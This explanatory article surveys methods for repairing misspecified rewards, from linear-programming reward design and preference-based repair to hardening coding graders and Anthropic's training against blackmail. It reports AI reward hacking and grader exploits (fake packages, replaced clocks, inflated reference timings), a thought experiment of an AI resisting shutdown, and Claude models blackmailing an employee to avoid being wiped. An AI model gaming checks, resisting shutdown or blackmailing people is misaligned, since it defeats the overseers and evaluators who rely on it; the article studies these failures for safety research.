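Each check is a linear requirement on the rewards, because the expected return of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of them. Zhang and Parkes can therefore find the smallest incentives with linear programming, a standard technique that handles large problems well and detects when no solution exists. For example, suppose an environment has two states, the reward depends only on the state, and the designer wants the system to stay wherever it is. Staying in the first state is strictly best only if that state has the higher reward, and staying in the second is strictly best only if the second does,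 so no reward meets both requirements. If the reward can also depend on the action, the designer can reward staying directly.

Designers often know only what the system must not do, which makes the problem much harder. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) studied a designer who forbids certain actions in certain states and accepts any policy that avoids them. They proved that finding the smallest change to the reward is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Even guaranteeing an answer within a certain factor of the smallest is NP-hard, and that factor grows with the number of states and actions. The problem is harder than teaching one chosen policy, which involves a single set of linear requirements, because there may be exponentially many acceptable policies and the designer has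 to work out which of them requires the smallest change.

A policy that avoids everything forbidden may still be useless if, for example, it makes the system stand still. To keep a reward that produces such a policy from counting as a good solution, Banihashem and colleagues minimise the size of the change to the reward minus a multiple of how well the resulting policy does under the original reward.

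They also solve exactly the easy case in which actions don't affect what happens next. Suppose a forbidden action has a reward of 5, the best permitted one has a reward of 3, and the permitted action's reward must be higher by at least 0.2. If distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes, the smallest repair lowers the forbidden action's reward to 3.9 and raises the permitted one's to 4.1. The correction is split evenly because the calculation includes no information about which reward was wrong.

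The same mathematics can describe a repair or an attack. In reward poisoning, an attacker makes the smallest change to a reward that forces a system into a policy of the attacker's choosing, often keeping the change small to avoid detection. Banihashem and colleagues show that this problem is closely related to finding the smallest change that corrects behaviour. A designer who finds that somebody has altered only a few numbers therefore can't conclude that the alteration is harmless.

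### Learning a correction from comparisons

All these methods need a model of the environment and either a complete description of the wanted policy or a list of what is forbidden. Nobody has these for a fleet of cars on a busy motorway, but people can look at two runs and say which is better. A correction term learned from such comparisons can then replace an explicit solution.

Cao and colleagues leave an existing reward, which they call the prior, unchanged and train a neural network to produce a residual. The robot learns from the sum of the prior and the residual. They rescale the prior to a standard deviation of 1 and limit the residual to between −1 and 1. In their simulations, the prior was a hand-written formula, code written by GPT-5, or a reward learned from demonstrations.

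They compared these Residual Reward Models with PEBBLE, a method that learns the whole reward from comparisons, on eight simulated robot tasks with ten training runs each. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons in place of a human. On the four manipulation tasks where the robot received exact positions, all three kinds of prior clearly beat PEBBLE, and GPT-5's did best. On the walking tasks, the robots learned more slowly with GPT-5's rewards than with the hand-written ones.

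A separate experiment supports keeping the old reward fixed. Cao and colleagues started with a reward network trained on demonstrations of pressing a button. The robot never exceeded 20% success when they continued training that network on comparisons, but reached 100% when they froze it and trained a residual on top. They attribute the difference to the abrupt change in what the network was learning to predict, which made its scores worse.

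The limit on the residual also restricts how much a repair can change. If the rescaled prior rates one transition more than 2 points above another, feedback cannot reverse their order. This protects a good prior from bad feedback but could also preserve a serious fault. The method seems to work with some bad priors, since Cao and colleagues report that it is robust even to priors whose meaning they had reversed.

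The method worked much less well when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried it on rewards that systems were already hacking. Even with many comparisons, it often failed to learn an adequate correction. The likely reason is that their version drew pairs of trajectories from the current policy, choosing those whose ranking the model was least sure of. A car that has learned to circle loop A will produce two trajectories that both circle loop A, and a person's preference between them gives very little information about the intended route. In the robot experiments, the priors mostly pointed in the right direction, so the robots would sometimes have behaved well by chance.

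### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) for this harder situation. It also adds a learned correction term to a fixed proxy:

$$\hat r_{\text{new}}(s,a,s') = \hat r(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

Here $g$ is a neural network that assigns a correction to each transition from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$. Any true reward can be written this way, because it equals the proxy plus some correction. The approach assumes that $g$ is easier to learn than the full reward. PBRR differs from the residual method in how it trains $g$ and which trajectories it shows to people.

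The training minimises a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal L(g) = \mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal L^{+} + \lambda_2 \mathcal L^{-}.$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual loss for learning from preferences. If a person prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$, the model gives that choice a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the repaired return of $\tau_1$ minus that of $\tau_2$. The loss is large when the model gives the person's actual choices low probabilities. In the race, the original reward puts the honest route 7 points behind loop A, so the model gives a choice of the honest route a probability of about 1 in 1,100. If $g$ raises the honest route's return by 9 points relative to loop A's, the honest route leads by 2 and the probability rises to 88%.

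But $g$ can move the balance by 9 points in many ways. It can add 9 to the honest route, subtract 9 from loop A, or do some of each. $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ is the same in every case, so the other two parts of the loss determine which change $g$ makes.

$\mathcal L^{+}$ is the average of $g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2$ over the pairs of trajectories that the original proxy already ranks correctly, where $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along a trajectory. For example, the proxy correctly ranks the honest route above standing still, so this term pushes the correction on both towards zero. This assumes that when the proxy ranks a pair correctly, its rewards for both trajectories are also correct. That assumption can fail, because a proxy may give both trajectories too much reward and still rank them in the right order.

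$\mathcal L^{-}$ covers the pairs that the proxy gets wrong, and it penalises $g(\tau)^2$ only for the trajectory that the person preferred. Adding 9 points to the honest route would incur a penalty of 81, splitting the correction evenly would incur 20.25, and taking all 9 from loop A would incur none. PBRR therefore mostly lowers the reward of the bad behaviour, whereas the exact solution by Banihashem and colleagues divides the correction between the two trajectories. PBRR's approach reflects the view of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues that most known cases of reward hacking involve a proxy that gives too much reward to something.

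The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink from round to round, so these assumptions largely determine the result early on, when there are few comparisons, but the preferences can override them later.

PBRR also needs a reference policy, such as a simple rule or an older system, which supplies something to compare the trained system with. The reference doesn't have to be good, as long as it behaves differently from a system that is exploiting the proxy. One round then goes as follows:

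1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run that policy and the reference policy, and pair their trajectories.
3. Ask people which trajectory in each pair is better.
4. Refit $g$ to all the answers so far, and start again with the new reward.

In the race, the first round would compare loop A with the reference and lower loop A's reward. If the correction applied only to loop A's checkpoints, the next policy would take loop B, which the second round would detect. Each round is thus a search for the best remaining exploit.

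A fuller version of the algorithm is designed for cases where the reference policy is a poor guide. It tracks all policies that could still be optimal given the answers so far. If another comparison would be much more informative than comparing the current policy with the reference, the algorithm makes that comparison instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left this version out of their experiments because the set of possibly optimal policies is too hard to compute for complex rewards.

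### How well it worked

They tested PBRR in four simulated environments from an existing collection of reward-hacking problems.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | What a system trained on it does | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Ignores the political cost | Keeps strict rules when infections are low | Imitates real-world policies |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | Gives priority to cheap treatment | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money | Imitates a few expert demonstrations |
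| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp | Imitates a few human drivers |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Tomatoes look watered from the sprinkler square | Never waters all the tomatoes | Waters only some of the tomatoes |

One of the five methods compared trained on the faulty proxy without repairing it, with a penalty for straying from the reference policy. Two others learned a reward from scratch, one of them with a similar penalty. The last two were the residual method and a variant of it with both the penalty and comparisons against the reference policy. A system trained on the true reward provided the best achievable result for comparison.

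After two rounds of repair, PBRR was well ahead of every alternative in three environments and level with one of the methods that learned from scratch in traffic. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative and outperformed its own reference policy in all four environments. It was also steadier in every environment except the insulin one. Several of the other methods got worse, or swung up and down, as they collected more preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to small changes in the reward causing large changes in behaviour, which fits the sudden jumps that Xu and Marklund and colleagues describe. Steadiness matters because designers who can't measure the true objective don't know when to stop.

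Removing parts of the method showed that both the loss and the choice of comparisons matter. With only the standard preference loss, PBRR was less stable and scored lower in all four environments, and the repaired reward began to give high reward to poor actions that the reference policy took. This is to be expected without $\mathcal L^{-}$, because a person can prefer the reference policy to an exploit without thinking the reference policy is good, but raising its reward treats it as good. The residual methods were still less efficient than PBRR when given the three-part loss, except in traffic.

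PBRR depended less on its other assumptions. It still matched or beat the alternatives when its reference policy was random. It also stayed ahead in the insulin task, where the proxy undervalues good treatment because it costs more, so one might have expected PBRR's tendency to lower rewards to hurt its performance.

These results come from three training runs per method, which is few for such variable algorithms. In every environment except traffic, PBRR beat every alternative by a statistically significant amount in at least one round. This is a fairly weak test, since there were several rounds in which it could happen.

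The preferences also came from a program rather than from people. The program compared complete trajectories using the true reward, with some random error. An insulin trajectory has 5,760 steps, and a doctor probably could not compare two of them as reliably. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reasonably say that collecting so many expert judgements would have been prohibitively expensive, but it is unclear how much of the reduction in feedback would remain with real experts.

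The mathematical guarantees are of limited help. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the fuller version's total shortfall from the best policy grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. This proof applies only if the true return is a linear function of known features, and it doesn't cover the simpler version that they tested. For the simpler version, they prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. But this proof requires error-free preferences, and the simulated preferences contained errors. Being at least as good as the reference policy also means very little when that policy waters only some of the tomatoes, and almost nothing when it is random.

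They also checked whether the repaired rewards still worked with further training. New policies trained on them from different random starting points consistently performed well. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, training for longer than during the repair gave equal or better results. In the insulin task, longer training eventually made performance worse, probably because the repaired reward was still misspecified and the training during the repair had been too short to reveal it.

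## How narrow repairs fail and create new proxies

A repaired reward can work well at first and then fail, as the insulin reward did when training continued. AI safety researchers have long argued that such failures tend to recur, because when a repair blocks one high-scoring behaviour, training often finds a similar one.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose designers train a system on a proxy, then forbid a behaviour they dislike. The system behaved that way because the behaviour scored well, and similar behaviours probably score well for the same reason. The highest-scoring option left is therefore likely to resemble the forbidden behaviour closely but fall just outside the wording of the ban. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy.

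As the race showed, banning one exploit achieves little while another still scores higher than the intended behaviour. Let Π be the policies that training is able to find, and let $\pi_h$ be the best policy that does the task as intended. The exploits that matter are

$$E = \{\pi \in \Pi : \pi \text{ fails the true objective and } J_{\hat r}(\pi) > J_{\hat r}(\pi_h)\}.$$

In the race, E contained only loops A and B, so two bans would have been enough.

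E is too large to ban piece by piece only if three conditions hold. The system has to choose actions for their results, or come from a search that does, so that another route to the same result is about as attractive as the one it lost. The environment has to be so rich that nobody can list every behaviour similar to a banned one. Noughts and crosses fails this condition, because a designer who bans the centre square can check the other eight and see that none works like the centre. The designers must also lack an exact definition of success. Chess is too big to check move by move, but its rules define checkmate exactly, so a chess program doesn't need a list of bad moves.

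Douglas Lenat saw something similar in the early 1980s with Eurisko, a program that designed fleets for a naval wargame. Eurisko used warships as fuel tenders, which could trade places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 so that the swap was no longer instant. According to Lenat, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one of them, a damaged ship sank itself to keep the fleet agile.

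Arbital's *Patch resistance*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls a problem patch-resistant if most simple solutions would only make it reappear somewhere else. Its main example is a shutdown button:

1. The designers write a shutdown function. The AI can edit its own code and deletes the function, because it can achieve its goals better if nobody switches it off.
2. The designers deduct a million points if the AI deletes the function or stops it from working. The AI writes another function that restarts it after the shutdown.
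3. The designers deduct a million points if the AI keeps operating after a shutdown. The AI builds a separate system that pursues its goals while it is off.

A larger penalty wouldn't help, since the AI never incurs it. The problem keeps returning because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal.

Arbital traces other cases to the complexity of what people want. An AI that maximises smiles might pin people's lips into place. If the designers reward the brain states behind smiles instead, it might propose heroin. If they then exclude artificial drugs, it might propose genetic changes that make the body produce its own opiates. Each patch rules out one wrong answer without specifying the many details that must all be correct at once.

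These are thought experiments about systems far more capable than those that existed at the time. They explain how patching could fail, but whether it does in practice depends on how many exploits there are and how good the search for them is.

### Closing exploits in coding tasks

Coding tasks are a good place to test this because researchers can count how often an attack gets past the grader. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, asked leading models to pass the graders of 1,968 command-line tasks without doing the tasks. The models succeeded on 323 (16%). One task was to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Some models installed empty packages with the right names, others started a dummy process, and others replaced the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected text. A fix that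 blocked only one of these methods would have left the others available.

Zhong and colleagues then automated the patching. One model, the hacker, looks for an exploit, and another, the fixer, edits the grader to block it. A solver then checks that the grader still accepts an honest solution, and the cycle repeats. They used a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, as hacker and fixer, and tested the repaired graders against stronger models. In some tests they described publicly reported exploits to the attacking model, and in others they gave it no hints.

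| Test | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro with hints | 62% succeed | 0% |
| KernelBench: attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 76% succeed | 0% |
| KernelBench: attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 without hints | 61% succeed | 0% |
| Terminal Bench: attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro with hints | 50% succeed | 39% |
| Terminal Bench: attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 39% succeed | 17% |
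| Terminal Bench: honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% pass | 65% |

KernelBench tasks require fast code for graphics processors. All of the tasks tested use the same grader, so a defence found on one task protects the rest. Terminal Bench covers many kinds of command-line work with different graders. One of its tasks requires the model to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the test container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no edit to the grader can enable it to distinguish the two.

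Even on KernelBench, the loop's hacker, which could read the grader's code, was still finding new exploits after 14 rounds. The outside attackers, which could not read it, had scored zero since the eighth. The grader divides the reference program's running time by the submission's. A known exploit replaces the clock so that the submission seems to take no time. The hacker also found a way to increase the reference program's time, by locating the program in memory and giving it useless work, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times.

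Getting to zero also required a second repair. Without it, the final grader rejected every honest solution along with every attack, because one defence had disabled a standard function for loading custom code. Zhong and colleagues had the fixer relax the excessive defences, after which the grader accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions and still blocked the attacks. When they relaxed the fifth round's grader in the same way, 61% of Gemini's attacks without hints succeeded again, which showed that some of the early success in blocking attacks had come from rejecting nearly everything.

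The search for exploits can also stop too early. In one comparison, the hacker could not read the grader's code and the tasks did not share fixes. It stopped finding exploits after two rounds, yet Claude Opus 4.7 still succeeded in 61% of its attacks without hints, the same rate as before the repair. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report, describes patching coding environments until a dedicated hacking agent could no longer find an exploit in any of them. That result calls for caution, because how much it proves depends on the agent. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on another model, describes auditing the environments before training and still merging 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run.

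Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found that a stronger model exploited more tasks. On 49 bug-fixing tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found wrong solutions that passed the tests for 22.4% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the same prompt and tests, did so for 57.8%. Rajan also had one language model write extra tests to block the exploits and another judge whether they worked. The judge reported seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one was. Of the new tests, 61.9% rejected the correct solution.

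Better isolation seems to help. The method in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) lets the attacker read the grader but not edit it, and resumes the attack after each accepted repair. Rajan reports that weak-to-strong hardening with an isolated grader cut Claude Opus 5's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

All these tests used models that were told to cheat and had a limited number of attempts. Reinforcement learning searches for much longer and strengthens whatever works. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, using simulated regulations instead of coding tasks. They trained a model to maximize its score under rules such as those on airline tickets or drug patents. Whenever it found a loophole, they added a rule to close it, and any strategy that broke an added rule earned nothing.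 Over ten rounds, the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that real regulators had later closed, compared with 43% for a model that saw its own growing list of rules but received no training.

In five of these environments, they continued for 100 rounds. The best scores came early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. In the drug patent and credit card environments, the model kept the same basic exploit and adapted its description to the wording of the patches. Multiplying the penalties by as much as 20 delayed the first loophole but hardly changed the total number the model found. Liu and colleagues conclude that many patches blocked the visible form of an exploit and left its mechanism intact.

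Their set-up encourages this result, because it gave a bonus for beating the best score so far, and a language model both simulated the consequences and judged what counted as a loophole. Still, it is the closest of these experiments to the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument, and the exploits did shift to new loopholes. On KernelBench they stopped for attackers who could not read the grader, and on Terminal Bench they became rarer. Penalising behaviour that a monitor detects can also teach a system to hide it, and Rajan cites studies in which models evaded monitors during reinforcement learning.

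### Learning what the patches have in common

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a way to avoid endless patching. A cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its designers forbid breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, then a red one. A person would soon realise that the designers don't want any vases broken, and Armstrong proposes that the robot should learn this too, by inferring what general behaviour the patches are meant to prevent. Even the first patch requires some generalisation, since the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light. Armstrong hopes that a system could eventually infer quite different restrictions from enough examples, but he leaves open whether it might learn to manipulate the people who supply them.

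He later tried a simple form of self-correction in a small game. The player must get people safely off the right side of the screen, and a yellow bar grows with each rescue. A reward model trained on recordings of good play learned to recognise the growing bar instead of the rescue. When the player blew somebody up, a large yellow frowning face appeared over the bar. The reward model scored these images even higher, so the trained agent blew people up. Armstrong's method added the high-scoring images to the training data as examples of low reward. An agent trained on the corrected reward saved almost everyone.

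The bad examples removed the exploit, but they did not teach the reward to tell a rescue from a moving bar. When someone reran the experiment, the corrected reward still responded to the bar moving without a rescue about as often as before. Adding pictures of rescues in which the bar stayed still, labelled as good, reduced that response from 0.52 to 0.19.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical version of a related idea. It treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, on the assumption that designers tend to choose a proxy that works well in the environment they have in mind. If M is that environment, then

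$$P(r \mid \hat r, M) \propto P(\hat r \mid r, M)\,P(r),$$

where $P(\hat r \mid r, M)$ is higher when the best policy for the proxy $\hat r$ earns more of the true reward r in M. Suppose designers write a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. Because M contained no lava, true rewards that make lava terrible, neutral or wonderful all explain the designers' choice equally well. A robot that plans for the worst of these possibilities goes around the lava, whereas one that takes the written reward literally may drive through it.

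This caution also makes the robot avoid new things that are harmless or useful. The method also depends on the proxy having worked in the original environment. In the race, following loop A earned the most reward as written, so the calculation would count the reward as evidence that the designers wanted looping. Each later patch could count as further evidence about what they wanted, but the system would need a model of designers who overlook exploits.

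### Adding missing attributes one at a time

Some proxies fail because they leave out something that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which a person wants more of every attribute, but limited resources prevent them all from rising indefinitely. The proxy covers only some of these attributes. Lowering an omitted attribute frees resources for the ones the proxy covers, so if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

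This becomes a disaster when two further conditions hold. First, any sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or bad for the person, which often follows from diminishing returns. Second, an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that full optimisation then pushes the person's utility below any chosen level, regardless of which attributes the proxy includes or which optimiser the designers use.

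One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If the proxy includes only two of these attributes, whichever two they are, utility rises at first as the system optimizes the proxy, then falls below where it started.

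With the same numbers, designers could add attributes to the proxy one by one. If no attribute can fall below zero, fully optimising one attribute gives a total utility of 10, two give 14.1, three give 17.3 and all four give 20. Each addition helps, but if total utility started at 18, optimising any proxy except the complete one would still lower it. If the last missing attribute can fall far below zero, omitting it can outweigh the gains from all the earlier additions, so designers who have fixed several omissions can't assume that the remaining loss is small.

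The theorem describes optimisation carried to its limit, and stopping early can keep the initial gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose changing the proxy as the system works. At each step, the person chooses the J attributes that would bring the most utility for the resources they use, and replaces them when conditions change. This guarantees improvement up to a point if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. The person must also know the state of every attribute, including ones like well-being that are hard to measure. The system must not prevent the updates, as an AI that resisted its shutdown button probably would.

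### Fitting a reward too closely or too loosely

Designers also have to decide how closely a system's desires should fit the repaired reward. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) discusses this choice for a hypothetical, somewhat brain-like AI in which one learning process builds an understanding of the world and another adjusts the AI's desires to match the reward. The longer the second process runs, the better the desires fit the reward, including its mistakes. If the reward depends on human approval, the AI may come to want approval by any means, including by threatening the people who give it.

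Designers could stop adjusting the desires before this happens, but then the AI keeps whatever desires it had at that point, which may depend on the order of its experiences or even on a random seed. Byrnes considers it a more serious risk that the AI will misapply its desires in new situations. A desire for "human flourishing" rests on a loose bundle of associations, and new technology may create cases where only some of them apply. A person can then consult their own moral reactions, but the AI may extend the concept in a way that no person would.

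Stopping early also assumes that the AI learns the right desire first. Byrnes doubts this because getting caught misleading people produces a visible reaction, so an AI may learn not to get caught more easily than it learns not to mislead. More selective methods might do better. In Byrnes's account, people learn compassion from others who are physically present and don't unlearn it when those people are absent.

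Byrnes offers no solution, and the argument concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built. One reader replied that current language models such as Claude already reason well about fairly unfamiliar moral questions. Byrnes had already argued in a footnote that such questions are less unfamiliar than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Neither has a test of truly new situations. For repairs to a reward, the trade-off is that more training can lead the system to find the remaining faults, while less training may leave it with a poor grasp of the part of the reward that is right.

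### How a length penalty becomes a proxy

A repair can itself become something to exploit. Reward models often favour long answers, and training then produces padding. In experiments by Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, ordinary reinforcement learning doubled a small model's average answer on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The obvious correction term is a charge for each token:

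$$R' = R - \lambda \ell,$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the answer and λ sets the charge. The designers want to stop rewarding padding, but this formula rewards brevity whether or not the answer is any good.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the penalty per token, λ, is 0.0001. If a model can solve a hard problem 40% of the time by writing 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the attempt earns 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 on average. Giving up after 100 tokens earns −0.01, so training favours giving up. Halving λ fixes this case, since the long attempt now earns 0.15. But on a problem that the model solves only 20% of the time with 5,000 tokens, the attempt earns −0.05 and giving up earns −0.005, so training still favours giving up.

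Li and colleagues found this pattern at every λ they tried. Answers quickly became shorter and the task reward fell. Their alternative multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as an answer gets longer relative to other answers to the same question:

$$R' = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}.$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the average length and α sets the strength. A wrong answer that earned zero still earns zero, however short it is. The paper compares this with other repairs on two sets of mathematics problems, the difficult AIME competition and the easier MATH500.

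| Repair | AIME score | AIME tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Cut answers off at about 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Subtract points from correct answers according to their relative length | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| Multiply by the length factor | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The cut-off hurt performance most on hard problems, where the model needed more room to reason. Subtracting points only from correct answers removed the incentive to give up, but it badly hurt performance on the easier problems, where Li and colleagues think it encouraged shallow reasoning. Designers who tested either repair on only one set of problems could have missed the harm.

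The multiplied factor avoided both problems, and on the chat benchmark it kept answers at 1,178 tokens while scoring slightly higher than ordinary training. Its strength, α, still has to be tuned. With α = 1, answers became much shorter and the model improved little over its starting point, so Li and colleagues used 0.33. The factor also favours the shorter of two equally rewarded answers, even if a reader would have learned more from the longer one. The method's designers produced these results, so an independent comparison would be useful.

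Other researchers have tried to remove length bias from the reward model, which is possible only when the reward is a learned model rather than a program that checks answers. A fixed penalty per token assumes that every extra token inflates the score by the same amount. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains a small model to estimate how excess reward actually varies with length. It reports better results on several benchmarks and a smaller difference in length between the answers the reward model scores higher and those it scores lower.

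In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers discouraged the reward model from relying on spurious signals such as length, which worked better than adding a length penalty to an ordinary reward model. With stronger settings, the corrected model ranked shorter answers higher, and the researchers took this as a sign of reduced bias. But it could also mean that the model had started to favour brevity. To find out, researchers would have to test whether it still prefers longer answers on questions where they are better.

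## When broader training corrects more than fixing the failed cases

Padding is easy to describe, and designers can count tokens to see whether a repair has reduced it. Other failures come from a wider gap in what a model has learned, and training on the failed cases may make the model pass the tests without closing that gap. Anthropic ran into this problem while trying to stop its Claude models from blackmailing people in a test.

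The test gives a model access to a fictional organisation's email, which reveals that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe. Researchers call this kind of failure agentic misalignment because it occurs when a model acts as an agent, using tools such as email on its own initiative.

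### Three possible causes

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the model's misbehaviour. Anthropic's training for good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded something like blackmail, which would call for changing the reward. Training for other skills, such as coding, might have generalised badly, which would call for changing that training. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on its original training text, which includes plenty of science fiction about AIs that turn on people. That would call for better safety training.

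They concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, whereas the model acted on its own in the blackmail test. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if part of its safety training applied only to the Claude character. Training the underlying model on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, with the rest of the training unchanged. Misbehaviour also fell during later reinforcement learning, although either of the other explanations would suggest a rise.

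That last result is better evidence against the first explanation than against the second. The reinforcement learning used only environments meant to teach harmlessness, so it did not test the effects of training in coding or mathematics. The success of extra safety data also does not prove that a lack of it caused the failure, since good safety training might hide a fault that came from elsewhere.

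### Showing the right action and explaining it

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious fix, training the model on scenarios built like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of these, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival system. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not act unethically and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime.

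| Added training data | Size in tokens | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with the right action | About 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with the right action and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

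The small improvement in the second row surprised the researchers, because every transcript showed the right action in nearly the same situation as the test. For the third row, they gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the answers, then deleted those instructions before training. The most effective set of instructions was to acknowledge uncertainty, avoid deception, work within rules and leave final decisions to humans. A model trained on the resulting answers learns to reason this way without the instructions.

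In one of these answers, an AI whose employer is judging it by an unfair measure has the chance to falsify performance data. It considers its obligations, decides to finish its assigned work, and plans to object to the measure through proper channels. Without the extra instructions, Claude also turned down sabotage, but it spent less effort explaining why. The results were similar when every data set contained 8,000 transcripts, so the difference did not come from the number of examples.

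In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses it. For example, a user responsible for a power grid's security asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated response to cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests requiring more human control over actions with larger effects. Training on three million tokens of such conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

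The answers were also produced differently. For each piece of advice, Claude wrote a first answer, then a fresh copy of Claude rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the values and character the company wants Claude to have. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, not much below the original 22%. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions gave a rate of 2%, which was within the margin of error.

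So a broad subject did little good without carefully written answers. The unrewritten advice did worse than the narrow set that showed only the right action, though the narrow set was also much larger. The 28-fold saving may therefore come as much from the rewriting as from the change of subject. Rewriting the answers to the test-like scenarios in the same way would help separate the two effects.

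### When the test score stops being informative

Training directly on the failed cases also makes the test less useful. Suppose a gap in training makes a model misbehave 20% of the time in each of 20 kinds of situation, and a repair completely fixes only one kind. Misbehavior on a test of that kind will fall from 20% to zero, while the average over all 20 will fall only to 19%. These numbers are invented, but Kutasov and colleagues found the same pattern in their audits.

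Training on test-like scenarios reduced blackmail and the other tested failures, but it did not reduce misalignment in Anthropic's automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall audit result, ahead of models trained on 30 million or 85 million tokens of scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues consider training directly on such scenarios risky because it can make misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

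Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the test-like scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very unlike that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model, none of which was trained on the test-like scenarios. This evidence is weaker than the controlled experiments because the models also differ in other ways.

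Kutasov and colleagues still think it is sensible to train directly on the cases that matter when the problem is narrow, such as a particular jailbreak (a way of phrasing a request that gets around safety training). Examples of one jailbreak may cover most of that problem, whereas examples of blackmail cover only a small part of what an AI agent might do wrong. Developers therefore need some idea of how broad a fault is before they can choose a repair, and they can't learn this from the score on the original test.

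### Training on documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues tried a still broader approach, training the underlying model on documents about the constitution and fiction about admirable AIs, all generated with language models. The documents resembled blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts, and the stories included many about ordinary but difficult conversations. The material did not target blackmail, but training on a large collection of it reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These rates come from models at an early stage of training, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.

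Models learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from the same material written as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models acquire facts mainly from ordinary text and learn from chats how to use them. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they hadn't just learned to recite it. Their learning was still incomplete, since they gave somewhat different answers about "what Claude thinks" and "what you think", and this difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

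The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, and a small change to that training helped further. Anthropic added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of its chat environments. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful for answering them, but models improved faster on the agentic tests. This result fits the theory that training without tools had left a gap.

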